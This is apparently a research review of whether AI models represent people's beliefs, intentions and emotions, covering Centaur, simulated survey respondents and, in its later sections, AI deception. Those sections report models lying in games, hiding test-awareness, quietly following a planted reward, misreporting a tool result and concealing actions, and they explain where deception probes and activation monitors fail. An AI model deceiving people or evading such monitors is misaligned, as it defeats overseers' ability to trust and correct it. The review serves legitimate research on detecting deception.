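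Intentions can be studied without faces or voices. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a 1944 experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. The viewers attributed intentions, emotions and personalities to the shapes. Heider argued that intentional action differs from physical causation because someone who fails to reach a goal will try another way. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) continues this line of research with a dataset called PHASE. The same brief search found no test of a video generator on such films.

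*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) uses a test that researchers could adapt. A girl or a dog approaches one of two objects, the objects swap places, and the viewer chooses the more likely continuation. A viewer who thinks the girl wanted the object should expect her to go to its new place, while one who noticed only her movement would expect her to go to the same place as before. In a control version, something inanimate moves instead.

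For a generator, the film could show a circle that goes to either a blue or a red square and then returns to its starting point. The squares then swap places, and the generator continues the film. Each square should be on the left in half of the films, so that the circle's goal isn't correlated with its direction. Every film should end on one of the same two frames, regardless of which square the circle approached. Researchers could then train a probe on the activations that produce the first new frame, to see whether they contain information about which square the circle approached.

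Patching would test whether the generator uses that information. Researchers would copy those activations from a film in which the circle went to the blue square into one in which it went to the red square, with the squares' positions swapped. If the circle then heads for the blue square, the activations carry its target and not just a direction of movement. Researchers could run Heider's test by adding a wall between the circle and the square. The circle should go around the wall if it has a goal, and run into it if it is only repeating a movement.

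The generator might still be tracking which square the circle last touched. A test could have another shape push the circle into the blue square, producing the same contact without suggesting that the circle wanted to go there. If the generator still sent the circle back to blue just as often, it would be tracking contact rather than intention. Adding a second circle with the opposite goal would then test whether the generator can match each intention to the right shape.

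## Can a model that imitates people be trusted as a model of people?

A video generator can correctly send the circle back to the blue square by tracking either the circle's goal or only its last contact, so a correct film doesn't show which one it tracks. Researchers who use models to study people face the same uncertainty. Some want to predict what people will do, such as how they will answer a new survey question, and others want to explain why. Surface correlates of a mental state are often enough for prediction, but they give the wrong explanation, and the predictions also fail when the correlates no longer accompany the state.

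Suppose 1,000 customers complain to the appliance shop every year. Of these, 200 are angry and use rude words, and 60% of them leave. The other 800 are calm and polite, and 10% of them leave. A model that has learned only how often rude and polite customers leave will correctly predict 200 departures. The shop then introduces an online form that rejects rude words. The model now receives 1,000 polite complaints and predicts 100 departures, but just as many customers are angry, and 200 still leave. A manager who thought the model explained why customers leave might have introduced the form to retain customers.

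### Centaur

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduces Centaur, a single model trained to predict people's choices in many tasks. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on Psych-101, a dataset that describes 160 experiments in ordinary language and includes about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Participants choose between slot machines, for example, or guess the weather from tarot cards. The researchers trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the model's own, to predict the choices but not the surrounding text.

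They tested Centaur on participants it hadn't been trained on, and on experiments missing from Psych-101. The table converts their scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to a person's actual choice:

| | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
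| Familiar task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |

In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' behavior better than the psychologists' models did. Fine-tuning also improved predictions about logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101.

Centaur made these predictions after seeing each participant's earlier choices. In a harder test, it had to continue from its own choices. On a slot-machine task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar machines about as much as they did. In another experiment, it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, a gap similar to the one people show.

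Binz and colleagues also scanned the brains of 94 people making choices, and used regression to predict the activity in each brain region from Centaur's residual stream. Centaur's activations predicted this activity better than Llama's did, and much better than the internal values of a conventional psychological model. For scans of people reading simple sentences, fine-tuning improved the predictions only slightly, and the improvement wasn't significant in any single layer.

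Like a successful probe, this match shows only that the activations contain related information. Centaur and the brain may still reach their choices in different ways. A residual stream also contains thousands of numbers, so it gives the regression far more predictors than a conventional model does.

### Objections to Centaur

One of the tasks, the two-step task, shows how hard it is to infer a cause from matching behavior. A participant picks a spaceship, lands on a planet and asks an alien for treasure. Each spaceship usually flies to one planet but occasionally goes to the other. Suppose someone finds treasure after one of these rare flights. A person who repeats whatever worked last time will take the same spaceship again, while a person who plans will take the other one, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure.

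Some people plan, some repeat earlier choices and some do a bit of both, and Centaur's simulated participants show the same mixture. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts this match but points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning. Centaur could still have learned to plan, since a network can learn a mechanism that nobody built into it. The match alone can't show that it did, so researchers would have to look inside the network.

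Other critics suspect that Centaur uses shortcuts. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted choices much better than the psychologists' models. The rest of the text might have contained enough clues to fill the gap. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore made larger changes to the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions entirely, replaced them with a command to always output the letter J, or removed everything except the participants' key presses. With no instructions or misleading ones, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks.

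The misleading instruction doesn't seem like a fair test, because the rest of the text shows participants pressing other keys as well. A model that predicts people should therefore not expect these participants to follow the instruction. The result with only the key presses is harder to dismiss, because Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks, probably by using patterns such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

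These may be real human habits, so using them for prediction is legitimate. But a high score that depends on them is weak evidence that Centaur represents what a participant is trying to do. Centaur predicted better with the original instructions on every task, so it was using them for something. Liu and Ding therefore go too far when they conclude that it "does not truly understand instructions".

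*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more broadly that Binz and colleagues didn't test Centaur severely enough. It says the model lacks basic human limitations and therefore behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions. It adds that even a model that passed more severe tests might explain nothing.

Binz and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. They partly answered the last point in their original paper, where they presented Centaur as a step toward a theory rather than the theory itself, and gave an example of how it could help. Participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate a possible explanation, which was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Written as a formula,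 this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, and Centaur scored 72.5.

The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was supported by a more reliable expert. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the score improved to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

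Lin (2023), in *The scientific value of explanation and prediction*, expected disputes over neural networks to prompt work that reconciles explanation with prediction, and the work with Centaur is a good example. Researchers used Centaur to measure how predictable the choices were and to find where the simple rule failed. Their explanation was a formula that anyone can read, and they didn't need to know how Centaur made its predictions.

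### Simulated survey respondents

Pollsters and social scientists also ask language models to answer surveys in place of people. In 2024, Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with more than 1,000 people and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The agents predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, such an agent would match 68%.

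Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, note that the model behind those agents may have seen the survey's results in training. They ran 19 studies, many of them new, on real people and their "digital twins". Each twin was GPT-4.1 with one person's answers to 500 earlier questions in its prompt.

The twins' accuracy was about 75%, measured by how close their answers came to the person's on the scale provided. But random answers scored 63%, and a prompt with only 14 demographic facts did about as well as one with the full set of answers. The correlation between twins and their human counterparts averaged only 0.2 across outcomes. The twins' average answers were also off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error from averaging the answers of ten real people.

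The detailed prompts did help tell people apart. A conventional machine-learning method would have needed results from about 180 people in the same study to match the twins' correlation. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur as the underlying model, but it did poorly, possibly because of its older base model or the format of the questions.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled out memorized results by registering GPT-4.1's predictions before anyone had answered. They simulated 1,271 people from an earlier survey of the Baltimore area and predicted the results for 22 new questions. The table shows how well the model ranked the questions (a rank correlation of 1 is perfect). The last column compares two random halves of the real respondents, to show how stable the human ranking is:

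| Questions ranked by | Model | Other half of the respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| How much answers vary | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

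The model's predictions are useful for choosing which questions to ask people, but not for replacing their answers. The model predicted that people walked a few times a week, but they walked a few times a month. It also predicted that 64% had opened a window in the past day, but 37.5% had.

Simulations do worse as substitutes for polls. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents estimate public opinion poorly, especially for Republicans and Black adults, exaggerate differences between groups, and make some opinions look nearly universal. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a Verasight report, found errors of about two points on much-polled questions such as approval of President Trump, but up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent ones. Newer models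 were no more accurate. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, also from Verasight, covers 14 races and puts the typical error in the margin at 8.3 points for simulated surveys and 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in these findings, but they are consistent with Pew's.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with a simple statistical method fitted to other people's answers. The best model scored 0.81 and the statistical method 0.82, while real answers from the same people scored 0.89. In the Baltimore study, the questions were new, so statistical methods had no answers to learn from, and GPT-4.1 ranked the questions by average answer far better than those methods did. Language models therefore seem most useful where no human data exist, but that is also where their errors are hardest to measure.

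### What internal evidence could add

*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) observes that most evaluations report only final scores and offer little insight into why simulations fail. Exaggerated differences between groups, for example, could have more than one cause. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. If a model gives every simulated person the most likely answer for their group, simulated support will be 100% in the first group and zero in the second. The model might have reduced each person to a stereotype, or it might represent the 60% and 40% correctly and lose the variation only when it picks an answer. A probe for the share of supporters could help distinguish these possibilities, which call for different remedies.

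In the example of the shop, the chance that a customer leaves has two parts:

*P(leaves | letter) = P(leaves | angry) P(angry | letter) + P(leaves | calm) P(calm | letter)*

After the shop introduces the form, every letter is polite, but 20% of the writers are still angry, so the chance that a customer leaves is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20. A model that predicts departures directly from wording has no separate estimate of anger to correct. A model that represents anger can estimate it from other clues, such as the number of missed appointments, and still use what it has learned about angry customers.

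But a model that represents anger can also fail if it detects anger only from rude words. Before the shop introduces the form, researchers could test for this by removing the rude words from old letters and checking whether the model's internal representation of anger and its predicted departures stay the same.

There don't seem to be any studies that first establish whether a model represents someone's state and then check its predictions about real people once the usual link is broken. Some come close by testing only the model's behavior. Binz and colleagues gave a task a new cover story without changing the task itself, and Centaur's predictions held up. *Plausible but Not Valid* changed one fact about a simulated respondent at a time and compared the effects with real people's answers. The human data supported some effects, such as that of a person's role, but not others, such as that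 of gender. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews earlier work that found models' survey answers change with the order and labels of the options, which is some evidence that the answers don't come from a stable opinion.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) links edits inside a model to agents' later behavior, though only for simulated agents. The researchers edit the model's representation of an agent's belief or desire, and the model predicts which goal the agent will now pursue. Separately, they give the simulated agent the same belief or desire and let it choose a goal. If the two goals match more often than they would by chance, the model has learned something about what such states cause.

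Researchers could do much the same with people by telling a random half of a sample, truthfully, that crime near their homes has fallen, then asking everyone how safe they think their area is and how often they plan to walk. In a model that simulates the other half, they would edit the representation of each person's belief about safety by the amount that real beliefs changed. If the simulated plans changed as much as the real ones, and an equally large edit to an unrelated representation had no such effect, researchers could trust the model to predict the effects of other changes in that belief.

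### Should AI systems model people at all?

An AI system can also use a model of people to choose its own actions, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. Human values are hard to specify, so many proposals for safe artificial general intelligence have the system learn them from what people say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant, both associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged caution in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* and called for more work on approaches that don't use human models. By "human models" they mean what such systems learn, as well as other attempts to model human thinking and behavior.

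One concern is manipulation. Suppose developers train the shop's chatbot to get good customer ratings. A chatbot that can predict customers' reactions could raise its ratings by arranging repairs or by finding an apology that makes people stop complaining while their machines stay broken. Training could teach it to do the second without anyone intending it, because both lead to good ratings.

A model of people can also make a system harder to evaluate. Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. A system starts with a pool of plans, half of them good, and uses a perfect model of the evaluator to propose only those the evaluator will approve. By Bayes' rule, 82% of its proposals are good. The evaluator then approves every proposal, so the approvals give no further information about which ones are good.

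Now suppose another system has no model of the evaluator but tests its plans in some independent way, and 82% of its proposals are also good. The evaluator's approval then raises the chance that a plan is good from 82% to 95%. A system that models the evaluator has already used the evaluator's judgment to choose its plans, so that judgment can't also serve as a check. A system that designs its own plans could be even worse, because it could search for bad plans that look good.

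The usual reply is that a system has to understand people in order to serve them. A household robot that knew nothing about people would have no reason to treat a dead parent's letters differently from old newspapers. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell proposed a system that starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns it by interacting with them. Such a system treats the person's objections as evidence of what they want, not just as obstacles.

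Avoiding human models would also be difficult in practice. Language models learn about emotions, beliefs and users' wishes from ordinary text, so developers would have to give up most of their training data. This may be feasible for a system that only proves theorems or designs materials, but hardly for an assistant. For assistants, it seems more realistic to look for checks that don't depend on human approval, and internal evidence could be one. If a chatbot's estimate of a customer's patience affected whether it arranged a repair, researchers might discover this by editing the estimate, even if every customer was satisfied. The check would stay independent only if developers didn't also train the chatbot to pass it.

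### Could a simulated person matter morally?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised a more speculative worry, which he calls "mind crime". A system might predict what a person will do by simulating their mind in so much detail that the simulation is conscious. Making the simulation suffer, or deleting it, could then be seriously wrong.

Present evidence is very far from showing whether a model's simulation of a person is conscious. The representations found so far, such as labels that connect characters to drinks, don't require a detailed simulation of anyone. Digital twins whose answers correlate at 0.2 with those of the people they imitate don't seem to be detailed copies either. Better predictions wouldn't settle the question, because a statistical formula could predict people more accurately than a conscious simulation does. There is also no agreed way to tell from a model's representations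 whether anything is conscious.

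## What do these representations mean for a model's ability to deceive?

Deceiving someone means deliberately leading them to believe something one takes to be false, or keeping them believing it. A model doesn't need a conscious simulation of the person to do this, but it needs more than the ability to write false sentences, since a false sentence can also be a mistake, a joke or a line in a novel.

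### The parts of deception

Suppose a customer thinks the warranty on a washing machine has expired, when it actually runs until March. To deceive this customer, the shop's chatbot has to represent the fact that the warranty is valid and, separately, the customer's belief that it isn't. It also has to predict how different replies would change that belief, and it has to tend to choose a reply that misleads. Its predictions might look like this:

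| Reply | Chance that the customer then thinks the warranty has expired |
|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the warranty | 80% |
| "Your warranty runs until March" | 5% |
| "Most machines this old are out of warranty" | 95% |

An honest chatbot could make exactly the same predictions. Either chatbot can choose the reply *m* with the highest expected value,

*V(m) = Σ_b P(b | m) u(b)*

where *b* stands for each thing the customer might believe afterward. The honest chatbot's *u* is high when the belief matches the facts, so it mentions March. The deceptive chatbot's *u* is high when the customer pays for the repair, so it writes about most machines. That sentence may even be true, so checking the chatbot's statements against the facts wouldn't expose it.

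Teaching and tact depend on the same kinds of knowledge and predictions as deception. A teacher has to know both the right answer and the student's wrong one, and to predict which explanation will help. A tactful person predicts which words will hurt. Developers therefore can't remove a model's ability to represent other people's beliefs without making it a worse teacher. It makes more sense for them to look for the tendency to mislead.

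The evidence for these parts is uneven. Models have learned many facts, and the experiments on Carla's cup and Anna's cup show that some models can distinguish a character's belief from other people's beliefs or from reality, at least in short texts. There is less evidence that models predict the effect of their own words. The Anthropic researchers who computed emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also steered it with the vectors for the other party's emotion while it answered "Hi, Claude." The model reassured the user when steered with the "afraid" vector and apologized when steered with the "angry" one. The model's representation of a listener can therefore change what it says, but this doesn't show that it predicts how the listener will respond.

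### Acting on what others know

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) had 28 models and ten people play a game that requires using such knowledge. Two teams of two watch objects move between containers in a room, and players who leave the room miss the later moves. One player can then earn a point by naming what is in a container. Before that, the model can pass without losing points, or give up half a point to ask or tell someone what the container holds.

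The right choice depends on what the others know. A teammate who missed a move needs to be told, but telling a teammate who is already right wastes half a point. Players may also lie. If an opponent is about to give the right answer, a successful lie loses half a point but denies the other team a full one. If the opponent is already wrong, the model should pass. A model that lies only when the opponent would otherwise be right is probably using an estimate of the opponent's belief. If it lies to opponents every time, it may only be following a rule to lie to them.

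Models that could reason in writing did well, and the best were nearly perfect at working out what they and the others knew. They also lied more, and the lies were better aimed. Among models that had to act immediately, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The table gives average scores for some of the more successful models without written reasoning. In the last column, a list of what each player knows or believes replaces the story:

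| What the model has to get right | Story | List |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is missing information itself | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Whether its teammate is missing information | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Whether it is dealing with a teammate or an opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |
| When to lie to an opponent | 14.8% | 28.6% |

A model that always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50% in the first four rows. The models did much better at reporting beliefs than at acting on them. When Ackerman asked a similar group of models to say in one word what a mistaken teammate thinks is in the container, they were right 99.7% of the time. So a high score on a false-belief test is a poor guide to whether a model will use the belief when choosing an action.

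Lying well was rare even with the list, so tracking beliefs can't have been the only obstacle. Without written reasoning, models tended to tell whoever had to answer what was in the container, even an opponent. They may not have worked out that a lie would help, or their training may have discouraged it. The average also varied too much between models to support a firmer conclusion. Among models that reason in writing, the newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, and Ackerman suggests that character training may be the reason. That would fit the idea that the tendency to deceive can change while the ability remains. But the game allowed lying, as poker allows bluffing, so these lies reveal little about how a model treats its users.

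Longer stories gave some evidence that the successful models were tracking beliefs. When models answered without written reasoning, adding irrelevant events had little effect on their accuracy, but adding changes in what a teammate knew reduced it. The models were worst at recognizing their own ignorance. After leaving a room, they usually failed to consider that its contents might have changed. They can therefore mislead a teammate by mistakenly passing on outdated information, which isn't deception.

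### Persuasion and negotiation

Models that understand people better might also be better at influencing them. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Representations in Large Language Models* reports that models which predicted their counterpart's emotions more accurately got better results in simulated negotiations. This is a correlation across models, and a larger model could be better at both tasks for unrelated reasons. To test whether the emotion estimates matter, researchers would have to change them inside one model without affecting its other abilities and see whether it negotiates worse.

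The strongest evidence that models can influence people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. People rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it in writing with an AI or a human. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

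The AI's advantage over expert debaters seems to come from supplying more information, as it was instructed to do, rather than from reading people better. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had practiced against it disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points.

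The limited AI still did as well as some of the best debaters in the world, so it may have been judging its listeners well too. The study doesn't test this, because nobody examined or changed what the models represented about their listeners. Persuasion also isn't the same as deception, since accurate facts can change people's minds. But the study shows that models can have a large effect on what people believe, which makes it more important to know whether a model believes what it says.

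### Can a belief be read apart from the words?

Researchers have looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates what the model takes to be true from what it takes to be false. If the activations stayed on the "false" side while the model wrote that a warranty had expired, the model would be contradicting its own belief.

Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find one without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave a model pairs of opposite statements and trained a probe to assign each statement a probability, *p⁺* or *p⁻*, so as to minimize

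*(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that negating a statement tends to flip whether most people believe it, just as it flips whether the statement is true. A probe for popular opinion could therefore satisfy the formula just as well, and it would give the wrong answer about every common misconception. They concluded from this problem, and from the failure of labeled probes on negated sentences, that existing methods hadn't found beliefs in models, but not that models have none.

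In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger and colleagues explained part of the failure on negations. They found one direction that separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", and another along which true and false swap sides when "not" is present. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions. Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates them and makes the probe more reliable.

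Even a perfect truth probe couldn't detect lies on its own. A novelist who has a salesman falsely claim that a warranty has expired knows the claim is false but isn't deceiving anyone. A lie detector would also have to detect that the model is presenting the sentence to someone as true.

### Probes for deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect deception more directly by training linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one probe on true statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. The statements were the same in both cases, so the probe had to rely on the effect of the instruction. They trained another on honest and deceptive answers in role-play scenarios.

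The researchers tested the probes on cases such as a simulated trader who hides insider trading. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a deceptive response scores higher than an honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the best probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They nevertheless considered the probes too weak to be a robust defense.

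The training data is one reason for caution. A model told to pretend to be dishonest is playing a part, so a probe may learn to detect role play rather than an attempt to mislead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports failures on role play and spurious correlations. On its tests with personas and beliefs, the probe trained on instructions scored anywhere from 0.17 to 0.86, and the one trained on role play scored from 0.39 to 0.94. Another probe from the same group uses the difference between the model's activations for "Yes" and "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?" Its scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.96. The researchers who made it had to reverse its expected direction, so its output should not be read as the model admitting to deception. This much variation in scores suggests that the probes detect features that accompany deception in only some kinds of text.

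The stress-testing study proposes a new probe, trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, with answers that conflict with the model's instructions. A useful test for any such probe would put the same false sentence about a warranty in a chatbot's reply to a customer and in a salesman's line in a story that the user requested, and the probe should flag only the reply.

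False alarms are a problem even for a probe that usually ranks responses correctly. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of AI agents working under pressure. The probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified records when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

The consequences depend on how long the agents work. Suppose each record has 20 turns, an alarm on any turn triggers a review, and false alarms occur independently. At the 2% setting, the chance that an honest record triggers a review is

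*1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33*

If 100 of 10,000 records contain falsified results, the alarm will flag about 57 of them, along with about 3,300 honest records. This could be tolerable if a second, more intensive check reviews the flagged records, but the alarm alone is weak evidence against any particular agent.

In this test, Gemini produced the records, but the researchers replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. The probes can therefore show that a second model's activations distinguish falsified records, which is useful for auditing, but they can't show what Gemini believed when it produced the records.

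### Concealed emotions

People also deceive one another about how they feel. The researchers who made the emotion vectors for Sonnet 4.5 looked for hidden emotions using a separate set of dialogues, in which a character feels one emotion but displays another. In one dialogue, Cameron has just missed a promotion that was supposed to help pay medical bills. Cameron is desperate but calmly tells a coworker that the person who got it will do well. For 15 emotions, the researchers wrote 100 dialogues for each combination of a hidden emotion and a different displayed one, and computed vectors for the hidden emotions.

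The resulting vectors were most active when someone denied or avoided an emotion that the situation suggested, as in "I am not angry," so the researchers call them emotion deflection vectors. They do not represent a hidden feeling as such. When the researchers steered toward deflected fear, a character whose life was in danger said, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." Steering away from the ordinary vector for an emotion also removed the emotion from the text, but the character then tended to sound genuinely cheerful rather than evasive.

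The deflection vectors have little in common with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. After the researchers removed almost everything the ordinary vectors could account for, about 80% of each deflection vector's length remained. A monitor that checks only the ordinary anger vector could therefore miss a passage in which someone is hiding anger. For example, when users complained about the AI, the Assistant replied calmly and the ordinary anger vector showed little activity, but the vector for deflected anger was active.

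The vector represents an emotion that would fit the situation but that the speaker doesn't express, so its activity doesn't show that the Assistant was secretly angry. An accurate portrait of a patient shop assistant could contain the same representation. The vectors for hidden positive emotions were harder to interpret, and some deflection vectors were unexpectedly active on strongly positive prompts. Deflection vectors may be useful for finding passages to examine, but they don't show whether a speaker is lying about its feelings.

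### Turning activations into text

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained a model to describe activations in ordinary English. The method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a new activation *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*:

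*loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²*

If the description left out something important, the reconstructor would have trouble recovering it. But a private code would allow accurate reconstruction as well as readable English does, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 had written of what a model might be thinking at a given point in a text. After this stage, the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the figure only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

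The researchers used the tool to look for unspoken beliefs in Claude Opus 4.6, especially the belief that it was being tested. In the scenario with Kyle's affair, the model declined to blackmail him and didn't say that it suspected a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

To measure this more widely, they took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any token referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in the text it wrote. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted, and both were about designing evaluations. Steering the model toward the idea of being tested raised the share, and more realistic prompts generally lowered it or left it unchanged.

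These results show that the descriptions contain information the model doesn't write down. They show less clearly whether the model believes it is being tested. One description that was counted as evidence described a text as consistent with the format of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. A model could recognize that format without believing it is being tested, just as a student can recognize a question from an old exam without thinking that an exam is in progress. Making a prompt more realistic can't separate recognition from belief, because it removes both the familiar format and any reason to suspect a test.

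A smaller experiment tested whether the model uses the information found in the descriptions. A prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although it appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. Odd answers became more common than with a random vector, which suggests that the descriptions had captured something that influenced the choice. However, the behavior depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public service.

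The descriptions can also make a model's behavior look less sinister. In another test, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the misreported result, not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis supported this by finding that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer.

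### How the descriptions can be wrong

The verbalizer often invents details. Given a text about Korean history, it named a historical source that the text didn't mention. It is right more often about the general theme than about specifics, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim that the model suspects a test. The same patterns may not hold for claims about the model's thoughts.

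The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. Its early training may encourage this, because it learned from another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking. If the activation contains signs of a strange scenario, the verbalizer could plausibly write "the model suspects a test" whether or not the model does. Linear probes are less likely to make this kind of error because they can do little more than add up what is in the activation. The verbalizer's descriptions are therefore a good source of hypotheses, which researchers can test by steering or with other methods.

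In one test of the tool, the researchers already knew the cause of the model's behavior. Earlier work had trained the model to exploit flaws in an automated grader and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that investigated the model using the tool's descriptions could identify this cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the tool as a complement to other interpretability methods.

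The method needs about 500 tokens to describe each activation, which limits how widely developers can use it. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team is now concentrating on near-term safety work, including monitoring for misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words. The team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. In the episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it had done, for instance, its written output alone could have misled a reader.

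### Making self and other more alike

Monitoring tries to catch deception, while another approach tries to train it away. Carauleanu and colleagues start from the observation that deceivers have to treat what they believe differently from what they want someone else to believe. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), they fine-tuned models on pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about another person. Training reduced the difference between the activations for the two:

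*loss = ‖h(self) − h(other)‖²*

In the main test, a burglar wants to steal one of two objects, and the model has to tell the burglar which room to go to. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if it sent the burglar to the cheaper object. Training lowered the rate of such answers from 73.6% to 17.2% in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, from 100% to 9.3% in Gemma 2 27B, and from 100% to 2.7% in a 78-billion-parameter model. The models' general abilities declined little.

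These effects are large, but many people would say it is right to misdirect a burglar. The test therefore can't distinguish a more honest model from one that has become worse at protecting someone's property. The training prompts also resembled the test, so the models may have learned to name the room with the expensive object no matter who asks.

A more basic objection is that honest people also need to distinguish self from other. The chatbot can correct the customer about the warranty only if it represents the customer's belief as different from its own. Training that removes this difference makes the model a worse teacher. If the difference survives, perhaps in layers that the loss doesn't affect, the model still has the representation it needs to deceive.

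The training might still weaken the tendency to mislead without removing the ability to track beliefs, and Ackerman's game could show whether it does. Researchers would test a model before and after the training, both on turns where a teammate is wrong and needs the truth and on turns where an opponent is right and lying would help the model. If the model stopped lying to opponents but still told mistaken teammates what they had missed, the training would have changed how the model uses others' beliefs, not its ability to represent them.
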